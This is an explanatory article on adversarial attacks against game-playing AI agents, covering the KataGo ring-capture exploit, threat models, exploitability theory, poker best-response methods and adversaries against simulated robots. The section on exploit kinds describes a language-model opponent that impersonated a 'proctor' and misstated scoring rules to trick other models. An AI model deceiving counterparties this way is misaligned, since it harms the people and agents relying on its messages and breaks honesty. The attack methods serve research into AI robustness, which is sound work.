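# Exploiting AI opponents in competitive settings, and defending against it

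## What it means to exploit an AI opponent

Exploiting an AI opponent means beating or out-negotiating it by steering it into mistakes specific to it. The exploiter need not be good at the game in general. This research grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier mislabels. Most experiments use games because they have fixed rules and clear results. Developers have also applied similar training methods to driving, trading and negotiation, where other parties also have reasons to look for weaknesses. In this literature, the agent under attack is the *victim*, and an opponent optimised to beat that particular victim is an *adversary*.

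### A lost game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and a Go expert on the team reviewed one of the adversary's wins.

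KataGo played black, at a setting well above the level of the best human professionals. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. On move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that, by normal judgement, was already dead. KataGo surrounded the group with a connected ring of stones. From move 74 onwards the adversary spent more than a hundred moves building a second, wider enclosure around that ring. Up to move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole ring and the game.

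This adversary won about 97% of its games against KataGo at a comparable setting, yet it is a poor Go player. Over more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. A member of the team who is also a novice beat it. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's confidence in victory can stay high for many moves after its loss has become irreversible.

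### How KataGo chooses a move

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. KataGo's policy combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move (its policy head) and an estimate of the chance of winning (its value head). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At a position $x$ where KataGo is to move, it steps to the following position $c$ with the largest value of

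$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value estimates for $c$ and every position examined beyond it, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move that leads to $c$, and $S$ is the number of positions already examined in a branch. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves the network rates as plausible but the search has barely explored. At the opponent's turns the search flips the sign and takes the minimum, so it assumes the opponent picks the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search stops, KataGo favours the move with the most positions examined behind it.

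Researchers measure thinking time in *visits*, the number of positions examined per move. Without any search, KataGo's 2022 network plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman beyond 128 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for a later network at 64. The earlier estimate chains together results between different programs, so it assumes that ratings carry over from one opponent to another. That assumption fails against the adversary. Still, the margin is large in the experiments, which use from a few hundred to ten million visits. At ten million, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

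KataGo's search still depends on its network, because every value in the formula comes from the network's estimates, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. If those estimates are wrong in the same way for a whole family of positions, the search averages over the same error until it looks far enough ahead to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly.

The network learns its estimates through *self-play*. KataGo plays against itself, and training then adjusts the policy head to imitate the search's choices and the value head to predict who won. Since the network plays better with search than alone, each round moves it towards stronger play. The 2022 network was trained on about 57 million such games. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because a copy of the program will find and exploit them. Mistakes that neither copy ever provokes can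 survive, and closed rings of stones are very rare in ordinary Go.

### What the attacker can do and know

A *threat model* is security researchers' term for a statement of an attacker's powers. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) set out the threat model that the Go experiments later adopted. Its experiments used pairs of simulated robots that compete at tasks such as blocking a runner. The attacker controls only one of the two players, so it can affect the victim only through moves that any opponent could make. The victim's policy is frozen, so the victim does not learn from the games it loses.

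Freezing the victim simplifies the attacker's problem a great deal. Let $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ give the next state of the game when the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$ in state $s$. A victim with a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$ always draws its action from the same distribution in the same state, so one can fold it into the rules of the world:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

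Because the victim is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into a one-player learning problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward, can solve it. Wang and colleagues, working on Go, call the procedure *victim-play*. The adversary plays the victim repeatedly and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

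Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a frozen victim by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The assumption still favours the attacker, and Tseng and colleagues suggest, as one possible defence, a victim that keeps updating while adversaries probe it.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim. With *black-box access*, as in the robot experiments, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. With *gray-box access*, it can also run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights, the learned numbers inside the network. The Go adversary uses gray-box access in training and in its own search, where it queries KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has gray-box access to it, and KataGo is free to download.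 This access matters mainly for finding the exploit. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert used the same trick by hand against Go programs whose networks the team had never queried.

Most earlier attacks on trained agents instead altered the victim's inputs directly, for instance by adding faint noise to the image that a game-playing agent receives. Gleave and colleagues object that a real attacker can seldom do this. A pedestrian can step into a car's field of view but cannot change arbitrary pixels in its camera image or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival's market data but cannot change a third party's orders. The same objection applies to a 2022 attack by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play poorly at low visit counts by adding two stones to the board, so that the move history implied KataGo had just chosen a bad move. Wang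 and colleagues remark that an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves could make it resign.

### Telling an exploit from better play

An opponent that beats KataGo might just be better at Go. Training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply could produce a program that beats the current one without revealing a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. Such *non-transitivity* cannot arise if a single scale of strength decides who wins. Their baseline player is an amateur human.

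Researchers also compare the adversary's training with the victim's, because an adversary that needed as much training as its victim would be hard to distinguish from a rival program. The ring-building adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train, or 14% of the at least 15,900 used for KataGo. The share is that high partly because KataGo's own lengthy searches during the practice games used much of the compute. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, and a version with about half the training already won 94% of its games. The robot adversaries trained for less than 3% as many timesteps as their victims.

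The last link in the cycle is the weakest, because the adversary predicted humans' replies as if they were KataGo. The researchers acknowledge this and conjecture that a correct model of humans would not have changed much, since the adversary does poorly even against other versions of KataGo. Its 17-kyu grade is low enough that the link would probably hold even if they are somewhat wrong.

### Four kinds of exploit

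Some exploits rely on a technicality in the rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The standard rules for computer Go skip this step, so a player can lose the points for a region that everyone would regard as theirs if stray enemy stones remain there. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained secured one corner, left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area, and passed as soon as KataGo did. The adversary then won on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search.

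Other exploits put the victim in situations it handles badly. In one of the robot games, a runner wins by crossing a line and a blocker wins by stopping the runner. An ordinary trained blocker wins 47% of the time. The adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained as a blocker wins 86% of the time without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over even though it could have gone past.

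The Go game described earlier belongs to a third kind, the threat that the victim misjudges. Every stone was visible, but KataGo's evaluation missed the danger. In the games it loses this way, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

Agents built on language models can be exploited in a fourth way, because an opponent can talk to them. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) optimised a language-model opponent to earn as much as it could from other models in simple economic games. One game was a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, in which the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The opponent learned to send a fake notice from a "proctor" claiming that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid and that the system would turn any higher bid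 into 0. A target that believes the notice lets the opponent win the item for very little. In a bargaining game, the opponent misstated the scoring rule so that a small share looked like a large one. Some targets agreed to deals that left them worse off than walking away, which is recognisable as a mistake without comparing them to a baseline player.

The categories overlap. Tseng and colleagues found a Go attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents it from recapturing. The attack depends on both the rule and KataGo's misjudgement.

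### Unfair play and tampering

People who watch these games often feel that the adversary has cheated. The complaint is strongest against the passing trick, because KataGo would have won that game under human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules, that its network receives the rules in force as input, and that they had switched off the features that make it play in a more human way.

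Another objection is that the adversary's preparation was unfair. The ring-building adversary played about a million practice games against an opponent that couldn't learn from any of them. A human champion would consider those conditions very unfair, but deployed programs already play under similar ones. People play the same bot on a Go server repeatedly and adjust their play, while the bot doesn't change.

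Deceit is harder to justify. The economic games allowed free-form messages and did not forbid lying, so the fake proctor notice broke no rule of the experiment, though a real bidder who impersonated the auctioneer could face legal trouble. Wang, Politi and colleagues define adversarial behaviour by its outcomes, which puts hard bargaining and fabrication in the same class. This definition is sensible for measuring a victim's weakness, because the victim loses the same money either way, but it does not address whether the attacker behaved acceptably.

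Tampering with the game is not exploitation in this sense. If a chess program wins by overwriting the file that stores the position, the win is evidence about the software's security, not about its opponent's policy. Research on altered games is a borderline case. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker that deletes some of the victim's available actions in small poker games. In one test, deletions chosen by the attacker did 2.3 times as much damage as random ones. The paper treats the attack as a change to the game tree, the full set of possible courses of play, so a victim's strategy for the original game offers no direct defence. The fake proctor notice is close to tampering but remains legal, because the auction still accepted bids above 3 and the target could have made one.

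## What game theory promises and how exploitability is measured

Game theorists have defined exactly what counts as a weakness in a player. They have also proved that a player with no weakness exists for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nobody can compute such a player for a game as large as Go, so researchers estimate how far real programs fall short of it.

### Values, best responses and equilibria

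Researchers model Go and the robot contests as *two-player zero-sum Markov games*. The game is always in some state $s$, such as a board position. The players' actions, sometimes together with chance, determine the next state and each player's payoff, and one player's gain equals the other's loss. Let $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's expected total payoff when the players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Player 2's expected total payoff is then $u_2 = -u_1$.

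Suppose player 1 has to announce its policy in advance, and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. The most that player 1 can secure is

$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The right-hand expression applies when player 2 commits first. The two expressions are equal as long as players may randomise, and their common value is the *minimax value* of the game to player 1. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax value is 0. A player who picks each option with probability one third averages 0 even against an opponent who knows the policy.

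A *best response* to an opponent's policy is a policy that earns the most against it. Two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the game's value against anyone. This is because the opponent cannot raise its own payoff by switching policies at equilibrium, and the payoffs sum to zero, so it cannot lower the other player's payoff.

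The *exploitability* of a victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is what a best response earns against it, minus the value of the game to the attacker:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v_\alpha.$$

It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for a policy that some opponent can push below the game's value.

The formula can be applied to Go even though nobody knows the game's value to either colour. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) averages over the two seats. Since $v_1 + v_2 = 0$, the unknown values cancel, leaving half the sum of what best responses score from each side. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an adversary that wins 97% of its games, split evenly between black and white, scores an average of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game. The victim's exploitability is then at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

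### A worked example

Take a rock-paper-scissors victim that plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent who always plays paper earns

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$$

a round. Always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors earns −0.25. A mixture earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so no mixture does better than always-paper. The value of the game is 0, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25.

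Always-paper beats the victim, but it is a very poor policy in general because always-scissors beats it every round, giving it an exploitability of 1. The victim beats always-scissors by 0.25 a round, so the three policies form a cycle, as do the Go adversary, KataGo and a human amateur.

A player who mixes the three options equally earns exactly 0 against this victim, as it would against anyone else. Equilibrium play protects the player but does not exploit this opponent's bias. To gain the extra 0.25, an attacker has to deviate from equilibrium, which makes it exploitable too.

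### A fixed victim and a lower bound

Finding an equilibrium is hard because each player must guard against every possible reply, which is why the formula for the game's value contains both a maximum and a minimum. Freezing the victim removes the minimum and leaves the one-player learning problem of victim-play, whose optimal solution is a best response to the victim.

A learner with a limited training budget usually stops short of the optimum. Exploitability is a maximum over all policies, so the amount a particular adversary earns above the game's value is only a *lower bound* on it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker who mixed 60% paper with 40% rock would earn 0.15 and underestimate the weakness. One who tried only rock would earn nothing and might conclude that the victim had no weakness. So although a successful adversary demonstrates a flaw, failure to find one may only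 mean that the search was poor.

### Why self-play should work, and where it falls short

Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. One of them, *fictitious play*, dates from 1951. In each round, each player chooses an exact best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, the players keep switching between options in ever longer runs, but their average play converges to one third for each option.

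The proof is short for a related family of methods based on *regret*, which is how much more a player could have earned by using one fixed policy throughout. Suppose that over many games player 1 averages $\bar u$, player 2 averages $-\bar u$, and neither has a regret above $\varepsilon$ per game. To play its average policy, a player picks one of its past policies at random before a game and follows it to the end. A best response to player 2's average policy can earn at most $\bar u + \varepsilon$, and a best response to player 1's at most $-\bar u + \varepsilon$. These bounds sum to $2\varepsilon$, so exploitability averaged over the two seats is at most $\varepsilon$, and it shrinks to zero if regret per game does.

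Real training differs from the procedure in this proof. KataGo's training moves a neural network towards the choices of its own search, which are not an exact best response. Adjusting the network for one position also changes its output in others, so an error can persist across a family of positions. Users also run a single network from late in training, whereas the proof concerns a policy drawn at random from all the earlier ones.

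The bound on regret also has to hold against every policy, including those that neither copy tried. Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, and KataGo's tens of millions of training games cover very few of them. Timbers and colleagues point out that self-play agents have seen only a particular distribution of play. An opponent can take them outside that distribution with valid moves, either on purpose or by playing badly.

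Non-transitivity is another problem. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version of an agent trains only against the latest one, the agent switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It makes no overall progress, even though each version beats the one before it. According to *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on games with continuous ranges of actions, earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge.

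### How much do cycles matter among strong players?

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating $f$, and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole pool of agents.

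In the rock-paper-scissors example, the pool could consist of the victim, always-paper and always-scissors, weighted equally. Each agent's rating is then its average result against the pool, counting 0 for a game against itself. Always-scissors gets 0.25, the victim 0 and always-paper −0.25. Based on ratings alone, the victim should beat always-paper by 0.25 a round, but it loses by 0.25. The cyclic part accounts for this difference of 0.5 and is the same size in all three pairings. Always-paper is the only policy in the pool that exploits the victim, yet it has the lowest rating. Similarly, the Go adversary exploits its victim but has only a novice's rank on a public server.

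Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as assuming that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. They tested this on two resource-allocation games chosen for their strong cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas, the higher bid takes an area, and whoever takes more areas wins. Self-play did worse in both games than three methods that keep a population of agents, but this comparison counted only self-play's final agent. When the researchers kept all of its agents, self-play still came last in the other game but slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto. Some of its disadvantage therefore came from discarding old agents.

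In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about the games people actually play. They picture the policies in a game as a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling. Mid-level players have many styles that counter one another, whereas results between the best players depend mostly on skill. If they are right, cycles should hinder a program's training early on and matter much less later.

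The researchers proved only that the middle is wide. Their proof constructs policies that use their opening moves to signal an identity number, then win or throw the game according to a prearranged table. Each player can signal about 1,000 bits this way on a Go board, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. These policies are weak because they lose some games on purpose. The narrow top remains a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by sampling about 1,000 agents per game. The agents ran standard search algorithms at different depths and random seeds, and some tried to lose. The pattern appeared in all the real games, but Go was tested on a 3-by-3 board.

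This sample was unlikely to contain anything like the KataGo adversary, because the sampling did not optimise any agent against another's particular mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned a year earlier that an agent that looks inferior to everything in a sample may belong to a cycle whose other members the sample does not yet include.

Wang and colleagues contrast their Go results with the spinning-top argument, because they found a clear cycle that includes a superhuman program. How much this damages the hypothesis depends on the version. In the simplest version, policies fall into layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. The adversary, KataGo and the amateur would then all have to be in the same layer, which would make that layer wide. A looser version compares clusters of policies, with each side choosing its best mixture. It allows a weak policy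 to beat a strong one, so the Go results don't contradict it. They do make it less reassuring in practice, because a program can be far stronger than every human and still be far from equilibrium. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves caution that learning algorithms may find highly exploitable policies, and mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

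### Exact calculation and local best response in poker

In a small game, a computer can calculate a best response exactly. It works backwards from the end of the game, and at each of the attacker's decisions it picks the action that earns the most on average, given the known probability of each action the victim might take. In poker, the attacker can't see the victim's cards, so the calculation weights each hand the victim might hold by how likely the victim would have been to play the same way with that hand.

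By 2011 researchers could calculate exploitability exactly for strategies in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. This absolute measure of quality helped them improve their programs, and in 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved the game. The computation took more than 900 processor-years, and the strategy takes up 11 terabytes. In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points to about $10^{160}$, too many for exact calculation.

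*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, a substitute that requires less computation. It first treats all the two-card hands the victim could hold as equally likely. After each of the victim's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the victim would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This requires access to the victim's policy, since an observer at the table sees only the action.

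To choose its own action, the method looks one step ahead. It assumes that the victim may fold immediately, but that otherwise both players will put in no further raises. Let $P$ be the pot, $k$ the cost of calling, and $w$ the probability of winning once all the cards are out. Then

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)k,$$

$$U(\text{raise } a) = fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(k+a)\right],$$

where $a$ is the size of the raise, $f$ is the probability that the victim folds to it, and $w'$ is the probability of winning against the hands that don't fold. The method takes the action with the highest expected payoff and folds if none is positive. Because it plays legal poker throughout, its average winnings are a true lower bound on exploitability.

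Poker researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016, Slumbot and Act1. They found with 97.5% confidence that each program would lose more than 3,180 per hand to a worst-case opponent, over four times the loss from always folding. In the competition, the margins between the top three had been less than 24 per hand. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 there but lost more in Lisý and Bowling's test.

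Most of the damage came from a shortcut that made the game small enough to solve. The developers had grouped similar hands together, and the programs played every hand in a group the same way. The programs had therefore approximated an equilibrium of a simplified game. The convergence proof applied to that game but gave no protection in the real one.

The method's results also depend heavily on its settings. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won 763 a hand from Slumbot. When the researchers made it wait until the third of the four betting rounds to use them, it won 3,763, because it had been betting too much too early. The method can also miss a weakness entirely. It lost 536 a hand to a program that did not group its cards when both sides were limited to the same few bet sizes, although an exact calculation showed that the program was exploitable for 90. It won 2,403 once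 it could use bet sizes that the program had not been prepared for.

### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker, so it does not work for Go. Timbers and colleagues replaced those rules with a neural network that learns, from games against the fixed victim, how promising a situation is. Their *approximate best response* combines this network with a tree search that uses the victim's policy to choose the victim's moves. In games with hidden cards, the search samples the victim's cards from their exact probabilities given how the victim has played.

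They first tested the general attacker on seven small games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Against near-equilibrium policies, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true value. In no-limit poker, it won 1,259 a hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. This was more than the local method won without the waiting rule but much less than it won with the rule, so a general attacker can miss much of what a specialized one finds.

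For Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two victims with the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go and chess. The two differed in how their networks learned to evaluate positions. The weaker victim won only about 23% of its games against the stronger one, yet the attacker beat the weaker victim in roughly 20% of games and the stronger one in roughly 40%. The researchers take this as a sign that the stronger victim does worse against its worst-case opponent. That evidence is thin, because the attacker lost most of its games against both victims. A copy of either victim would have done better against it, so neither win rate gives an informative lower bound on exploitability.

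The result was very different when the researchers trained the attacker first against AlphaZero with almost no search, then raised AlphaZero's search in steps to 800 simulations a move. The paper reports a win rate of "around 90%". Wang and colleagues, citing its training curves, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. They estimate that at 800 simulations this AlphaZero is at least as strong as a top-200 professional, and possibly stronger than any human. Their own adversary later beat KataGo when KataGo used far more search than that.

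### Beyond two players and zero-sum games

The guarantee behind equilibrium play requires exactly two players with opposed interests. Consider a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1, and nobody pays if all three agree. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, in which each player expects 0. If two of the players switch to always choosing heads while the third still chooses at random, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average. The equilibrium condition doesn't rule this out, because neither opponent could have gained by switching to heads alone. If the pair instead share a secret random coin and always match each other, the third player loses 1 a round on average whatever policy it uses.

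The guarantee fails in bargaining, even with two players. Suppose two parties each demand a share of 10 units, and both get nothing if the demands exceed the total. Demanding 5 each is an equilibrium, but so is 9 for one and 1 for the other. An agent that always demands 5 gets nothing against an opponent who insists on 9. The opponent also loses the 5 it could have had. Equilibrium implies only that a player can't gain by deviating, so a deviation can still hurt the other player. An agent that adapts is no safer, because its best response to an opponent who insists on 9 is to accept 1.

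Exploitability needs a new definition in bargaining. In a zero-sum game, researchers can measure a player's losses against the value it would get if both sides played perfectly. Bargaining has no such single value, because different equilibria give a party different payoffs. Researchers can still add up how much each player would gain by changing its policy, and the total is zero at an equilibrium, but it no longer limits how much others can take from a player. A party that can walk away can secure the payoff from doing so, and researchers can use this as a baseline, though it is a low one.

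### The cost of finding a weakness

Optimal play is intractable in Go, so, as Wang and colleagues note, KataGo must have weak spots. Exploitability is a poor way to compare Go programs. If draws are ignored, one colour wins under perfect play. When a program that always plays the same move in the same position has that colour, either it holds the win against every opponent or some sequence of moves beats it every time. Averaged over both colours, its exploitability is therefore either 0 or 1, and a beginner's program and a superhuman one almost certainly both score 1.

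Exploitable policies differ in how much effort it takes to find a winning sequence. This is another reason to report an adversary's computing time alongside its win rate, as Wang and colleagues do. Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker, a simplified game used in research. A policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and one produced by seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm has 1.01, but the training curves showed that the second was harder to exploit. No general theorem gives the effort needed to exploit a trained network in advance. Researchers estimate it by mounting attacks, and a better attack can lower the estimate.

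## Experiments with simulated robots

An adversary's win rate is a lower bound on a victim's exploitability, but it doesn't show why the victim loses. Simulated robots are well suited to studying the reasons. Training an adversary against one takes about eight hours on four processor cores, so researchers can change one part of a contest, replay it a thousand times and compare the results. Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies with experiments of this kind in 2019, and other researchers have since tried newer attack algorithms on the same games.

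### The games and the attack

Another team had released the four games, along with trained agents, in 2018. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move, collide and fall. At each timestep, an agent receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. It then chooses how to move its body.

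You Shall Not Pass is the game between the runner and the blocker, both humanoid. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids face each other on a round platform, and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. The victims were a runner, three kickers and seven wrestlers. Each had learned by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps.

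Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps against one frozen victim. Its only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so nothing told it how to play. The learning algorithm was *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning that alternates between playing and adjusting the policy. After a batch of play, 16,384 timesteps in this case, PPO compares how each action turned out with what a second network had predicted for that situation. The difference is the action's *advantage* $A$. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximising the average over the batch of

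$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function replaces any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. Gleave and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so if a good action had a probability of 10%, the formula gives no further gain for raising it above 12%. This stops one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. Each adversary went through about 1,200 rounds of playing and adjusting.

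Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries for each victim and reported the best one's results over 1,000 games. The 86% win rate of the blocker that never stands up is one of these results. In Kick and Defend, the adversary played goalkeeper and also never stood up.

In Sumo Humans, a player who falls loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the platform instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, doing worse than an ordinary trained opponent.

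### Why the victims fall over

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won because its body, lying on the ground, was in the runner's way. They *masked* the runner by fixing the part of its input that gives the opponent's position at a value typical of the start of a game. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, even though masking made it worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, up from 47%. Only the runner's information about the adversary had changed, so that information must have caused the earlier losses.

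These results also form a cycle. The ordinary blocker usually beats the masked runner, the masked runner nearly always beats the adversary, the adversary usually beats the sighted runner, and the sighted runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the sighted runner had not learned to ignore an opponent lying on the floor.

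In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the masking test with adversaries they trained by the same method. Masking raised the runner's win rate from 48% to 97% and the share of games that the kicker won or drew from 45% to 97%. In Sumo Humans, the share rose only from 65% to 68%. The evidence that adversaries work through what the victim observes is therefore strong for two of the games and weak for sumo.

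In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) reversed the test by hiding the victim, a runner, from the adversary. When an ordinary blocker could not see the runner, its win rate fell from 38% to 1%. The win rate of an adversary trained by Gleave and colleagues' method fell only from 56% to 48%, so its success depended little on knowing where the runner was.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims might lose to any strange opponent because they had only ever met competent ones. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so strangeness alone wasn't enough to beat the victims there. In Kick and Defend, however, they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. A kicker that often fails to score against a goalkeeper that applies no force has a more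 basic problem, so a win against it is weaker evidence of a specific exploit.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the *activations* of the victims' networks, the values that the internal units produce at each timestep, and fitted a statistical model to those from games against one ordinary opponent. Under this model, the activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. Those from games against the random opponent were almost as unlikely, yet that opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even unfamiliar ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's. Unusual activations alone therefore don't explain why the attack works. The adversary presumably drives the network into particular unusual states that lead to bad actions, but this analysis doesn't identify them.

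Another hypothesis was that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the victim's inputs, as researchers had found with image classifiers. The adversary's joint positions make up 24 of those inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the attack did much worse in Sumo Ants. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison covers only two bodies, and a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

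### Changing the adversary's objective

Gleave and colleagues' attack maximises the adversary's own reward, which is enough if every gain for the adversary is an equal loss for the victim. Many games don't meet this condition, because designers often penalise both players for a draw or give out points during play for useful behaviour. Suppose an adversary can gather resources, which gives both players 10 points, or harass the victim, which gives the adversary 6 points and the victim none. An adversary that maximises only its own score will gather resources and leave the victim alone.

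Guo and colleagues therefore trained the adversary to maximise the difference

$$V_\alpha - V_\nu,$$

where $V_\alpha$ and $V_\nu$ are the total rewards that the adversary and the victim can expect. In the example, harassing now scores 6 and gathering scores 0. Their algorithm estimates the two totals with separate networks and applies PPO's clipping to each. In a strictly zero-sum game $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the difference is just $2V_\alpha$ and the method has no advantage over the older one. It also requires the attacker to know the victim's rewards as the game goes on. Guo and colleagues consider this realistic because both players can see statistics such as the number of units killed.

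The change mattered most in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies. The new adversary won 98% of its games against the victim, compared with 31% for one trained by the older method. It probably owed some of this success to ordinary good play rather than exploitation, though it is unclear how much. The victim was not a strong player to begin with, winning only 46% of its games against an ordinary opponent. It also still lost about three quarters of its games against the new adversary when the researchers hid that adversary from it. These losses were not simply due to the victim being unable to see its opponent, since it won or drew 98% of its games against the older adversary when that one was hidden.

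In Sumo Ants, the new objective led the adversary to a loophole. Under the original rules, which Guo and colleagues kept, a game is a draw if a player falls off the platform before touching its opponent. Their adversary learned to jump off, and it won or drew about 88% of its games that way. A draw that penalizes both players equally doesn't change the difference between their rewards, so it is better than a loss. Like the passing trick in Go, this exploits the rules rather than the victim's judgement, and masking the victim made almost no difference.

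In a more recent approach, a language model writes the adversary's reward function. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which OpenAI's GPT-4o receives a description of the game and its variables and writes four candidate reward functions as code. The researchers briefly train an adversary with each one. GPT-4o then compares the training results, picks the best candidate and uses it as the starting point for four more. The process settled within four rounds and needed only 32 calls to the model.

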